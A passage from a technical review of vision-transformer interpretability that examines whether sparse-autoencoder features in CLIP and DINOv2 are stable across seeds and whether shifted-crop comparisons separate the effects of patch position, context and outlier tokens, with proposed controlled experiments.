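| 8 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Agreement falls quickly as the dictionary grows. The dictionaries of Ro and colleagues are twice as large as the largest ones here, so if the trend continues, fewer of their features would reappear after retraining. Agreement can fall even when reconstruction stays good. For CLIP-B/16, the SAEs of all three sizes explained 93 or 94 per cent of the variation in the tokens.

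Even a feature that does reappear could have a different CDS, because the score depends on where a feature is active, and two features with similar dictionary vectors can be active on different parts of an image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing matching features had similar effects in DINOv2 and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. Li removed a feature at one layer, recorded the change in the model's output, and did the same with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

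Only 12 per cent of pairs passed in layer 6 of DINOv2, and 41 per cent in layer 11 of SigLIP. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 70 per cent passed with 3,072 features and 41 per cent with 6,144. None passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the matching found real counterparts. Close agreement in direction did not guarantee a pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with the most similar weights in layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. Li used a different type of SAE from Ro and colleagues, so the percentages may not apply to theirs.

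The features that matter most to the reconstruction are much more repeatable. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs with different seeds on SigLIP 2. The average similarity between matched features was 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 across the 512 with the most activation, which supplied about 99 per cent of total activation. Some of the others responded to recognisable but rare subjects, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts.

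The results of Ro and colleagues probably differ in the same way. The group sizes and the CDS histogram count every feature equally, however rarely it is active, so they depend heavily on rare features, which are the least likely to reappear. The activation on outlier tokens should be more repeatable. The CLIP SAEs reconstruct an outlier with 13 to 16 active features on average and leave 2 to 4 per cent of the variation unexplained. A few strong features must therefore account for most of the reconstruction, and strong features tend to reappear.

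The removal results could also hold even if the individual features changed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and counted a feature as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs. About 10 per cent of features were unstable, and longer training reduced the share only to about 8 per cent. But the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same set of directions, as if each SAE had divided the same region differently. Subtracting a whole group of features might therefore remove nearly the same content after retraining, even if no single feature kept its CDS. This remains a conjecture for CLIP, because a new SAE could also divide the region so that different parts fall above the cut-off.

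Training several SAEs on one encoder would settle much of this. The experimenter would match features across the SAEs, compare the two CDS values in each pair, and count how often the paired features fell into different groups. Comparing that count with the number of features that change groups between two image sets for a single SAE would isolate the effect of retraining.

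## Separating the effect of position from the effect of context

SCC moves every shared patch to a new grid cell, so the activation changes that Ro and colleagues measured could come from position alone, without any influence from the patches that entered the crop. The CDS depends only on how much a feature's activation changes, so it can't show whether position or context caused the change.

### Subtracting one crop from the other

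Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, split a model's output into three terms:

output ≈ f(image) + g(position) + h(image, position)

The content term f depends on the image alone. The position term g is a pattern over the grid that is the same for every image. The interaction term h covers everything that depends on content and position together, such as a response to blue patches that occurs only in the top rows.

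Take a shared patch with pixels *x*, which has position *p* and context *c* in the first crop, and *p′* and *c′* in the second. Subtracting the first output from the second gives

difference = [f(x, c′) − f(x, c)] + [g(p′) − g(p)] + [h(x, c′, p′) − h(x, c, p)]

The contribution that depends only on the patch's own pixels cancels out. The first bracket is the effect of context, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the effect of position, which would remain even in a model with no attention. The third can change with either context or position.

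Yang and colleagues assume that the content term for a piece of a photograph is the same in every crop. To estimate the three terms, they run the model on 768 random crops of the photograph and fit one content map that follows the photograph, one position map that stays with the grid, and a residual that they keep as small as possible. If their assumption held exactly, the first bracket would be zero and SCC would measure only position and interaction. Ro and colleagues attribute the same kind of difference to context.

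The fitted terms can't show which of these readings is correct, because none of them represents context. If a token changes with its surroundings, the change goes into the residual or is absorbed into an average over crops. The split is still useful for listing what may contribute to a measured difference.

### Traces of position in the output

Yang and colleagues give three pieces of evidence that positional embeddings leave a pattern in DINOv2's output. When they replaced the image with zeros, so that only the embeddings differed between patches, the output had much the same pattern as with ordinary images. A DINOv2 model trained without positional embeddings showed no such pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same part of the frame while the scene changed. The first result is the most direct because it shows that position alone can produce the pattern, although an input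 of zeros is unlike anything in the training data.

Using 100 ImageNet photographs, they also measured how strongly the output depends on a patch's coordinates, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.44 for DINOv2, 0.34 for DeiT3 and 0.11 for a CLIP model. Each figure comes from the token entries that depend most on position, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole token is positional. The CLIP model was trained further on image categories, unlike the encoders that Ro and colleagues studied.

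*What DINO saw* reports a similar ranking from a different test, which used linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates from its output token in 100 microscope images, which have no natural top or bottom. The probes explained 76 per cent of the variation in the coordinates for the base-size DINOv2 model, 97 per cent for a small DINOv3 model and 12 per cent for CLIP.

Position is therefore easy to read from DINOv2's output and hard to read from CLIP's. This reduces the confound for CLIP but doesn't remove it, because both tests mostly detect the position term g, and a change of position can also act through the interaction term. For example, position might help determine which of several similar background patches becomes an outlier. Moving the grid by one patch could then move the outlier across the picture, even if no probe could read coordinates from the tokens.

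An experimenter can remove an estimate of g before comparing the crops. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) averages the tokens in each grid cell over 5,000 images and uses each cell's average minus the overall average as the position term. After this term was subtracted, linear probes could no longer predict a patch's cell better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the position information is gone, because the subtraction gives every cell the same average, and a linear probe relies on differences between averages.

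*INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of position from only one image of random noise. It runs DINOv3 on the image, finds the few directions along which the tokens vary most, and removes them from the tokens of real photographs. This improved the matching of points between photographs by up to 6.6 percentage points. The false matches it corrects are mostly on plain background, which has little content. Outliers also tend to form there, so position could affect them more than it affects the average patch.

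Either correction would be easy to apply to both crops of an SCC pair. Neither removes the interaction term, so the remaining difference still couldn't be attributed to context alone.

### A feature tied to one grid cell

Suppose an SAE feature for CLIP-B/16 is active only in row 6, column 6 of the grid, whatever the picture shows. The region shared by the two crops starts at row 1, column 1 of the first crop and at row 0, column 0 of the second. Within that region, the feature's peak is therefore at (5, 5) in the first crop and (6, 6) in the second. The peak moves one patch down and one to the right, so the EMD is √2, or about 1.41 patches.

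Dividing by the diagonal of 18.4 patches gives a CDS of 0.077. This is below the cut-off of 0.14, so the feature would count as local even though it doesn't respond to any content.

For a shift of s patches, the EMD is s√2, and the CDS is s√2 / ((p − s)√2) = s / (p − s). The table gives the resulting scores.

| Shifting factor s | EMD in patches | CDS, CLIP-B/16 | CDS, CLIP-L/14 | CDS, CLIP-L/14-336px |
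|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| *Published cut-off* | | *0.14* | *0.20* | *0.13* |

With the published cut-offs, the same feature would change from local to global at s = 2 in CLIP-B/16 and at s = 3 in the other two encoders.

Similar features exist in other models. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the tokens after the second layer of four vision transformers with absolute embeddings. In a model trained on image categories, they found 20 positional features in a dictionary of 3,840. Most were active along one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together these bands covered the grid in order. When they set the 20 features to zero, a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact cell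 fell from 99.7 to 22.9 per cent. Setting 20 random features to zero left it at 99.1 per cent.

A feature that is equally active along a whole row would score even lower than one tied to a single cell. A sideways shift leaves the row unchanged, so the feature's activation moves only one patch at s = 1, giving a CDS of 1 / 18.4, or 0.054, in CLIP-B/16. Such features may be rare in the dictionaries of Ro and colleagues, which come from CLIP's final layer, where position is hard to read. In an early layer, they should appear in the low-scoring group.

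Repeating the test with larger shifts would help identify them. A feature that follows the photograph has an EMD of zero at every shift s, while one tied to a cell has an EMD that grows in proportion to s. A feature whose peak lands at random has a large EMD even at the smallest shift, and its EMD shrinks slowly as the shared region does.

Ro and colleagues varied s only for the attention maps in CLIP-L/14-336px. The EMD for ordinary tokens rose by only 31 per cent from s = 1 to s = 6, whereas a peak fixed to the grid would have moved six times as far. At s = 1, the EMD for outliers was more than three times the 1.41 patches expected from a fixed peak, and in DINOv2 it was nearly five times that distance. The outliers are therefore not simply fixed to grid cells, unlike the patterns Yang and colleagues saw in video.

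The lack of proportional growth doesn't rule out every effect of position. A pattern with several peaks can partly match itself after a shift. For example, stripes four columns apart line up again when the grid moves by four columns, so their EMD rises and then falls. This could happen in DINOv2's deeper layers, where Yang and colleagues found fine-grained positional patterns.

As a second check, the experimenter can compare the two activation maps by grid cell instead of by patch of the photograph, without running the model again. A feature tied to a cell then has an EMD of zero, while a fur detector with a single peak has one of 1.41. Computing both EMDs for every feature would show whether its activation follows the picture or the grid.

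### Moving the positions without moving the picture

Zhao and colleagues changed position directly in Qwen3-VL, whose vision encoder uses both a table of absolute position embeddings and rotary embeddings. They ran the encoder on a crop twice, first with the positions it would normally have as a separate image and then with the positions its patches had in the full picture. The pixels were the same both times, so any change in the output came from position.

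Restoring the full picture's absolute positions changed the encoder's output by a relative distance of 0.676, so the change was about two-thirds as long as the output vector. If the output kept its length, this would correspond to a cosine distance of about 0.23. Kumar and Jain found an average distance of 0.284 near objects when they changed both position and context in a small DINOv2 model. Position could therefore account for much of what a crop comparison measures, although the two results come from different models and layers.

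A one-patch shift would probably have a smaller effect than giving a crop the full picture's positions. Normally, Qwen3-VL stretches its whole table of position embeddings over any image it receives, including a crop. With the full picture's positions, the crop gets only its own part of the table. This changes both the spacing and the location of the positions, whereas the two crops in SCC use the same grid and differ by a single cell.

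Restoring the rotary positions changed the output by only 0.033. In Qwen2.5-VL, whose vision encoder has only rotary embeddings, doing so didn't change the output at all.

The reason is that a shift shared by all the patches cancels out. A rotary embedding treats the entries of a query or key as pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position. Let θ be the angle per step for one pair, *i* the position of the patch with the query and *j* the position of the patch with the key. If the angle from query to key was α before the rotation, that pair contributes

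|q| |k| cos( α + (j − i)θ )

to the match between them. Adding s to both positions leaves j − i unchanged. With 10 degrees per step, for example, patches in columns 3 and 7 have rotations of 30 and 70 degrees. If both move one column to the right, their rotations become 40 and 80 degrees, still 40 apart. The attention weights therefore stay the same, and so do the value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate. The same argument then applies to the next layer. The remaining 0.033 in Qwen3-VL is probably rounding error.

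In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found the same contrast in text classifiers. These classifiers often add blank tokens to make the texts in a batch equally long, and exclude the blanks from attention. Adding more blanks on the left moves every real token to a later position without giving it any new context.

When blank tokens shifted the positions of the real ones, classifiers built on the GPT-2 design, which has learned absolute positions, changed their predicted label in about one in five comparisons. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect, and reintroducing the shifted positions restored it. A Qwen3 model with rotary positions changed no labels. Kasa and colleagues also proved that the result must stay the same, apart from rounding, if the model uses positions only through the offsets between tokens and nothing else in the computation depends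 on the blanks.

The confound partly remains in rotary models, because shifting the crop also moves the image borders. A patch can gain information about its location by attending to the patches around it, since a patch at the left edge has no neighbours on its left. In four rotary models, Mannes and colleagues could read the rows and columns of border patches after four layers with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 14 to 56 per cent for interior patches, which suggests that position information starts at the edges.

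This explains how a probe can read the coordinates from DINOv3's tokens even though the model uses rotary embeddings. In a small experiment, *What DINO saw* also trained a single attention layer to output each patch's coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with rotary embeddings and failed without any positional signal. A model with rotary embeddings could therefore have a feature tied to the third row from the top, and in SCC that feature would move relative to the photograph, just as it would in a model with absolute embeddings.

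The CLS and register tokens can also provide a fixed reference. They have no grid cell, so a model may rotate the patches but not these tokens. Shifting the patches then changes their offset from these tokens, so the shift no longer cancels. Mannes and colleagues attribute about four-fifths of the early positional structure in DINOv3 to the registers.

### Background near objects in DINOv2

Kumar and Jain's results for background near objects show how much controlling for position can change a conclusion. They tested four DINOv2 models, small and base versions with and without registers, on 900 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with outlined objects.

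A background patch counted as near if the average distance from its pixels to the nearest object was 4 to 16 pixels, and as far if it was at least 64. Of the 1.4 million comparisons, 123,039 were near and 362,752 were far. Each ratio below is the average cosine distance of near patches divided by that of far patches.

| | Small | Small with registers | Base | Base with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
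| Highest ratio in any layer | 1.36 | 1.57 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| Ratio in the final layer | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Layer 5, same position in the crop | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| Layer 5, same position in the full image | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Image positions where near exceeds far | 49% | 88% | 55% | 99% |

Background near objects changed 32 to 67 per cent more than distant background at the layer where the contrast was largest, which was the sixth or seventh. Kumar and Jain call this a halo. By the final layer, the halo had shrunk in the models with registers, while in those without registers the distant background changed more.

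The halo might arise because objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph, which makes the background next to them more central too. Kumar and Jain first compared near and far patches at the same position in the crop, and the ratios stayed high. But those patches could still differ in their position in the full image, because the crops start at different places in the photograph. When they compared patches at the same position in the full image, the halo vanished in the two models without registers. In the models with registers, near patches still changed 8 and 20 per cent more than far ones.

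A likely reason central patches change more is that DINOv2 stretches its table of position embeddings to fit each input. A patch at the left edge of the photograph can appear only at the left edge of a crop, where its embedding is almost the same horizontally. A patch in the middle can land almost anywhere in the crop and get a very different embedding. Cropping can also remove context on every side of a central patch, whereas a patch at the edge of the photograph has no context beyond that edge to remove. Matching on image position evens out both effects on average, so it can't show which one produced the original halo.

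For models without registers, the experiment therefore couldn't detect any influence of nearby objects beyond the effect of image position, though such an influence may still exist. Kumar and Jain suggest that outliers dominate the changes in these models and hide a smaller effect of objects, but they haven't tested this. A simple test would be to repeat the matched comparison without the patches that are outliers in either image.

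In the models with registers, the remaining halo is narrow. Background 4 to 8 pixels from an object changed more than the average for the same image position, by 16 per cent of the model's mean change in the small model and 27 per cent in the base model. At 8 to 16 pixels the excess fell to 3 and 12 per cent, and beyond 16 pixels it was close to zero.

Some patches in the inner band probably contain part of an object. If a patch 14 pixels wide lies directly against a straight-edged object without containing any of it, its pixels are on average 7.5 pixels from the object. A patch with a smaller average therefore usually contains part of the object. Kumar and Jain acknowledge that such boundary patches may explain part of the halo. The 12 per cent in the outer band of the base model is better evidence that background tokens depend on the objects beside them.

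The other controls are weaker on this point. Sliding the object outlines removed the contrast at both layer 5 and layer 7, but it also moves the outlines away from the centre, so it can't separate the effect of objects from the effect of image position.

In the untrained networks, near patches changed slightly less than far ones, with differences of −0.009 to −0.003, compared with +0.074 in the trained model. The halo must therefore come from training. But the untrained networks hardly respond to cropping, so they can't show whether the trained model learned about objects or about position. Kumar and Jain ran both controls on the small model without registers. The halo in that model later disappeared when they controlled for image position, and they did not rerun the two earlier controls with that correction.

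They also note that matching on image position removes only an average effect of position, and that the crop sometimes removes the object itself along with the rest of the context. The results cover only one crop size and one collection of photographs with mostly central objects. An additional analysis shows only an association between the halo and changes in attention from background patches to objects.

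Using the same crop location for every photograph would give a better control. All the patches in a given cell of the crop would then have the same change of position and lose the same amount of picture on each side, whether or not an object was nearby. With 900 photographs, each cell would have about 80 near patches and 230 far ones on average. The change of position could still affect near and far patches differently through the interaction term, but its direct effect would be the same for both.

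### Crossing position with context

To separate the two effects within a single photograph, the experimenter needs four runs instead of two. Take the patch at the centre of the shared region in CLIP-B/16, which is at (7, 7) in the first crop and (6, 6) in the second. The four conditions combine each position with each context:

| Condition | Pixels in the input | Position given to the patch | Token |
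|---|---|---|---|
| A | First crop | Old, (7, 7) | F(x, p, c) |
| B | First crop | New, (6, 6) | F(x, p′, c) |
| C | Second crop | Old, (7, 7) | F(x, p, c′) |
| D | Second crop | New, (6, 6) | F(x, p′, c′) |

SCC compares only A with D. Comparing A with B shows the effect of position in the old context, and comparing A with C shows the effect of context at the old position. The differences between the tokens add up exactly:

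D − A = (B − A) + (C − A) + (D − B − C + A)

The last term is the interaction. If it is zero, changing the position has the same effect in both contexts. Cosine distances and EMDs don't add up in this way, so for those scores the experimenter should report the comparisons separately.

The results would distinguish features that SCC can confuse. A fur detector would keep its peak on the same patch in all four conditions. A feature tied to a grid cell would move 1.41 patches between A and B and stay in place between A and C. If a feature moved as far between A and C as between A and D, the new context alone could explain its movement. The same comparisons would show whether a change of position can move outliers when the picture stays the same.

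Conditions B and C require positions outside CLIP's normal grid, whose rows run from 0 to 13. In B, the whole first crop moves up and left by one cell, so its top row falls in row −1. In C, the bottom row of the second crop falls in row 14. One solution is to stretch the table of position embeddings from 14 by 14 to 16 by 16 cells and select the appropriate 14 by 14 window in each condition. Zhao and colleagues similarly computed embeddings for a full picture and selected those that belonged to a crop. Their method adds no new weights and leaves the attention computation unchanged.

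Stretching the table brings neighbouring embeddings closer together than they were in training. All four conditions should use the stretched table so that this change is the same in each. The experimenter should also compare A and D with ordinary runs on the two crops. If stretching alone changed the tokens as much as the shift does, the results might not apply to the model in normal use.

For Kumar and Jain's comparison, three of the conditions are easy to produce: the full image, the crop with the full image's positions, and the crop with its own positions. The first two differ only in context, and the last two differ only in position. The fourth condition, the full image with the crop's positions, would need positions well beyond the table. Even without it, the experimenter could compare the first two conditions to test whether the halo remains when position doesn't change.

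The full design works for models with absolute embeddings, such as CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, and for Qwen3-VL, which has both absolute and rotary embeddings. In a model with only rotary embeddings and no fixed reference tokens, A and B give the same result, as do C and D. SCC then measures the combined effect of the new patches and new borders. An experimenter could keep the borders fixed only by replacing the surroundings without moving the region, but would then face the problems of unnatural backgrounds.

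Another option is to use a model in which borders have no effect. *What DINO saw* describes versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 retrained to use ALiBi, which lowers the attention between patches according to their distance, measured as if opposite edges of the image touched. If distances wrap around this way along both axes, the row that enters at the bottom of the second crop is exactly as far from every shared patch as the row that left at the top, and likewise for columns. An ordinary SCC pair would then change only the context. But the result would describe the retrained model, and the original DINOv2 might use context differently.

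## Whether an unstable feature is a global one

Ro and colleagues treat a high CDS as a sign that a feature is global, meaning that it uses information from a wide area of the image. Controlling for position wouldn't show whether they are right, because a feature's activation can change for reasons that have little to do with how much of the image it uses.

### The argument from outlier tokens

Ro and colleagues observe that outlier tokens hold information about the whole image, that these tokens change position when the crop shifts by one patch, and that features with a high CDS are mostly active on them. They conclude that global signals are sensitive to small shifts while local signals stay with the visual content, so the CDS can separate the two.

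The first observation comes from earlier work, which supports it well for large models. Darcet and colleagues took one token per photograph from the giant DINOv2 model and trained a linear classifier on these tokens. The classifier named the type of aircraft correctly 17.1 per cent of the time with a random ordinary token and 79.1 per cent with an outlier token. For types of car, the figures were 10.8 and 85.2 per cent. Outliers usually sit on plain background, and a patch of clear sky looks much the same behind any aircraft, so this information must have come from other patches.

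The table shows how well single tokens predict ImageNet categories. Jiang and colleagues tested the large DINOv2 model, using a patch from the centre of the picture as the ordinary token. The other rows come from Baxevanakis and colleagues, who counted the longest 2 per cent of each model's tokens as outliers.

| Model | Ordinary token (%) | Outlier token (%) | CLS token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
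| DINOv2, large | 73.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6 | 57.0 | 74.8 |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2 | 69.5 | 75.8 |
| Swin, small | 74.1 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 80.9 |

In the large DINOv2 model, an outlier token does almost as well as the CLS token and beats the central patch by 11 points, even though the centre of a photograph often shows the object. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, has a similar gap between outliers and ordinary tokens. The last two models merge or group their patches in stages and have no CLS token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues used the average of the final tokens instead. In PVT, long tokens are worse than ordinary ones at predicting the category, so length alone doesn't show that a token holds global information.

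In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) traced one route by which such information may reach the outliers. In the large DINOv2 model, they selected background patches that receive more of the CLS token's attention in the final layer than any patch on the object. They found that, over the model's 24 layers, these patches first give unusually high attention to the CLS token, peaking at a weight of 0.40 in layer 15. Their tokens start to grow sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token's attention to them rises around layers 18 to 20.

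To test whether the early attention causes the growth, Ma and colleagues put a cap on the weight that any patch could give to the CLS token. They scaled up the patch's other weights so that the total was still one. The lower the cap, the shorter the outliers became:

| Highest weight allowed on the CLS token | Average length, outliers | Average length, other background |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 523 | 54 |
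| 0.3 | 354 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 |

Most of the growth therefore depends on input from the CLS token. Something else must contribute too, since the outliers were still two and a half times as long as other background tokens when the cap was zero. The experiment also can't show which part of the CLS token matters. That token starts as the same vector for every image, so a part that stays the same across images could trigger the growth. The evidence that outliers hold information about a particular image still comes mainly from the classifiers.

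So Ro and colleagues have good grounds for linking outliers with global information. But their conclusion about the CDS also requires that features move *because* they are global. The three observations show only that movement and global information occur together on outlier tokens. If that is the whole connection, the CDS can help find outlier features but may be of little use for judging the scope of other features. Checking whether a feature is mostly active on long tokens would find outlier features more directly, without shifted crops.

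### Global features that stay in place

A feature that is equally active on every patch, such as the indoor-scene feature described earlier, has a CDS of zero even if it depends on the whole image. Its total activation may also barely change. For example, if a feature averaged the blueness of all 196 patches in a CLIP-B/16 image, a one-patch shift would replace only 27 of them, so the average could change by at most about a seventh of its range.

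Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found features that may behave much the same way. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the base-size DINOv2 model with registers, then identified the features that contribute most to classifying ImageNet photographs. For several categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. When the animal is removed, they stop being active on the background, so they don't simply detect background.

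An Elsewhere feature's activation on a patch of grass therefore depends on an animal that may be many patches away. If two crops are one patch apart, both would usually contain the whole rabbit, and the feature would be active on the same grass around it. Its CDS would then be close to zero, and Ro and colleagues would count it as local. Fel and colleagues didn't calculate this score and published only examples as evidence, so we don't know how many such features there are.

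They also found hundreds of features that are active only on register tokens. The images that activate these features most strongly share properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or lens distortion. A register has no position in the grid, so these features can't have a CDS, and the score would miss some of the features that seem most clearly global in a model with registers. In a model without registers, outlier tokens might carry similar features, which would support Ro and colleagues' reading of the high-CDS group.

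Global information may also spread into background tokens of ordinary length. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each patch token and the CLS token in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet categories. Most of the patches with the highest similarity were in the background. Masking the half of the input patches most similar to the CLS token didn't reduce accuracy, so classification didn't depend on what those patches showed. Shi and colleagues infer that information about the object had spread into the background tokens.

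Registers removed the unusually long tokens but didn't change this pattern. The patch most similar to the CLS token lay within the box around the object in 42.7 per cent of images without registers and 41.5 per cent with them. For a convolutional network, with its averaged output in place of the CLS token, the figure was 68.4 per cent. Similarity to the CLS token is weaker evidence than a successful classifier, because tokens can share a component unrelated to the category. Still, if many ordinary background tokens hold information about the object, features on those tokens could be global without moving when the crop shifts.

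### Features that move because of a near tie

Movement under SCC doesn't show that a feature draws on a *wide* context. A change in one nearby patch, or in the positional embedding, could be enough to cause the movement.

A small shift in the crop can move the outlier a long way when many patches are almost equally likely to become it. Suppose a photograph has forty patches of plain sky, and the model's early layers give each one a suitability score. The two best patches score 8.02 and 8.01 and lie ten patches apart. If shifting the crop lowers the first score by 0.02, the outlier moves to the second patch. In CLIP-B/16, that photograph would contribute 10 / 18.4 = 0.54 to the CDS of a feature on the outlier. Two such moves in five photographs would give a CDS of 0.22, above the cut-off of 0.14, even if the outlier token's contents stayed the same.

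Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence that an outlier's location can change without much effect on its contents. They looked at neurons, here meaning units in the small network that processes each token after attention, and found that only a few were consistently very active on the top outlier. There were fewer than ten in layer 6 of OpenCLIP-B/16 and fewer than 25 in layer 17 of the large DINOv2 model. When they plotted some of these neurons' activations over the image, the active patches matched the outliers almost perfectly.

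To test whether the neurons determine where outliers appear, Jiang and colleagues took each neuron's highest activation in an image, copied it to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier appeared on the chosen patch. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The same procedure had little effect with random neurons, even when they gave those neurons the high activations of the original ones.

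They then moved the outliers out of the image, to an added token that starts as a list of zeros. With DINOv2, a linear classifier's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3 per cent. OpenCLIP-B/16's accuracy at matching photographs to category names stayed at 71.3 per cent. In DINOv2, a classifier that used only the added token was right 84.5 per cent of the time, the same as one that used only an original outlier.

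This supports the claim that outliers hold global information, since the added token has no pixels and must get its information about the picture from the other tokens. It also suggests that an outlier's location is nearly arbitrary, because a token with no location holds the information just as well. An outlier's large movement between two crops is therefore weak evidence of how much of the image its information comes from.

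An outlier's location does affect what the model loses. Jiang and colleagues used photographs of objects with a misleading word written over them. The words made CLIP give the wrong answer in 50.5 per cent of cases. Moving outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5 per cent, about the same as painting over the words. An outlier evidently displaces most of what its patch would otherwise contribute. This does little harm anywhere in a plain sky, which may explain why there are often many suitable places for an outlier.

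Near ties are still only a plausible explanation for the movement in SCC. Recording the neurons' activations on both crops could test it. If ties are responsible, the patch that becomes the outlier in the second crop should already have been a close runner-up in the first.

### How far outliers would move by chance

If outliers landed on random patches in each crop, they would still have an average EMD that depended on how many there were. In CLIP-B/16, the outlier EMD of 5.39 is below the 6.8 patches expected for one randomly placed outlier, so outliers seem to have kept some connection to their original places.

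But an image may have several outliers. With two equally weighted outliers in each crop, the EMD pairs them to minimize the total distance, and random placement gives an average of only about 5.7. More outliers would lower this further. The observed value is therefore close to what two randomly placed outliers per crop would give.

Outliers also tend to occur in plain patches, which limits where they can appear. If the only plain area were a strip of sky 13 patches wide and four high, two random patches within it would be about 4.8 patches apart. A fair baseline would keep the number of outliers in each photograph and their shares of attention, but draw new locations at random from that photograph's plain patches. Without that comparison, the average of 5.39 can't show whether outliers in CLIP-B/16 tend to stay near their old places.

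CLIP-L/14-336px gives a clearer result, because its outliers moved less than half as far as a single randomly placed outlier would. If each photograph had one outlier that either stayed put or jumped to a random patch, it would have jumped in about 43 per cent of photographs. With larger shifts, from s = 2 to s = 6, the outliers moved 59 to 66 per cent as far as expected by chance.

This levelling off is informative because the share of patches replaced in each crop kept growing, from 16 per cent at s = 2 to 44 per cent at s = 6. If outliers moved because they combined information from the whole image, one might expect them to move more as more of the image changed. Near ties would produce a plateau, since a small disturbance is enough to break a tie and a larger one adds little. The result fits near ties better, although a signal that depends on the whole image could also reach its maximum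 disruption at a small shift.

### What outlier tokens contain

A classifier shows what information one can extract from an outlier token, but the model may use the token for something else. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the outlier neurons in OpenCLIP-B/16 without moving their activations elsewhere, accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. They then gave each attention head an extra key and value, both averaged over 1,000 images and therefore the same for every picture, and accuracy fully recovered. So to classify a photograph, OpenCLIP needs only a constant contribution from its outliers.

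*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) suggests how a constant could be useful. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, some attention heads put much of their weight on background patches with small value vectors. A head's weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero, but putting them on a patch with a small value vector leaves the other tokens almost unchanged. Any plain patch could serve this purpose without holding information about the scene.

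*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) shows that a token can look constant and still hold information about the image. In the giant DINOv2 model, the register token with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, but a few very large entries dominate that comparison. The model scales these entries down before the next attention step, so the high similarity doesn't establish that the token barely depends on the image.

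By a rough calculation, a cosine similarity of 0.9989 still leaves room for the token to vary between images. Suppose the token is the sum of a fixed vector and a part that varies from image to image, with the varying parts at right angles to the fixed vector and to one another. The varying part is then about 3.3 per cent as long as the fixed one. In a token of length 500, similar to the outliers that Ma and colleagues measured, the varying part would be about 17 long. That is a third of the length of an ordinary token and could hold a good deal of information.

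In large DINOv2 models, this information does seem to affect the output. Lappe and Giese let the CLS token in the last layer draw on either the patches or the registers, but not both. In the small and base models, patches alone gave almost the same image description as the full model. In the giant model, registers alone came closer to the full description than patches alone did. Outliers may therefore supply image-specific information in a large DINOv2 model but mainly a constant in a base-size OpenCLIP model. Either result could depend on model size, training method or the task.

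An SAE also has to reproduce the constant part of an outlier, and it could do this with a few features that have nearly the same activation on every outlier, whatever the picture shows. Such features would move whenever the outliers moved and get a high CDS, but they would carry no information about the scene. In CLIP-B/16, the total activation of high-CDS features on outliers averages 83.5 with a spread of only 3.2, which would fit a large constant part. But constant features, which would be active on every outlier, can't make up all 7,247 features in the high-CDS group, since only about 13 features are active on a typical outlier. Counting how many different high-CDS features are active on outliers across many photographs, and measuring how much their activations vary, would help separate the constant part from the rest.

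*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* gives a very different account: outliers carry texture and background. The study trained separate SAEs on outlier and register tokens from layer 8 of two small DINOv2 models. An AI model then described the nine patches on which each feature was most active. For outlier features, it mostly described plain or textured background, while register features seemed to represent more meaningful subjects. This is weak evidence about what the outliers contain, because the AI model described the patches' own pixels. It would describe a token on a patch of sky as "sky" even if the token held information about an aircraft elsewhere in the picture.

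The study also set the five most active features of each token to zero, rebuilt the tokens from the SAE, and ran the rest of the model. The similarity of the final patch tokens to the originals fell by 0.31 per cent for outliers and 48.17 per cent for registers. Setting the five *least* active features to zero gave almost the same results, 0.28 and 47.05 per cent. But according to the study's training summary, only six features are active on each token, so the two sets of five would share at least four. The rebuilt registers also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals, so rebuilding them may have caused much of the drop. The larger drop for registers suggests that the final tokens depend far more on registers than on outliers, but not that they depend on the particular features removed.

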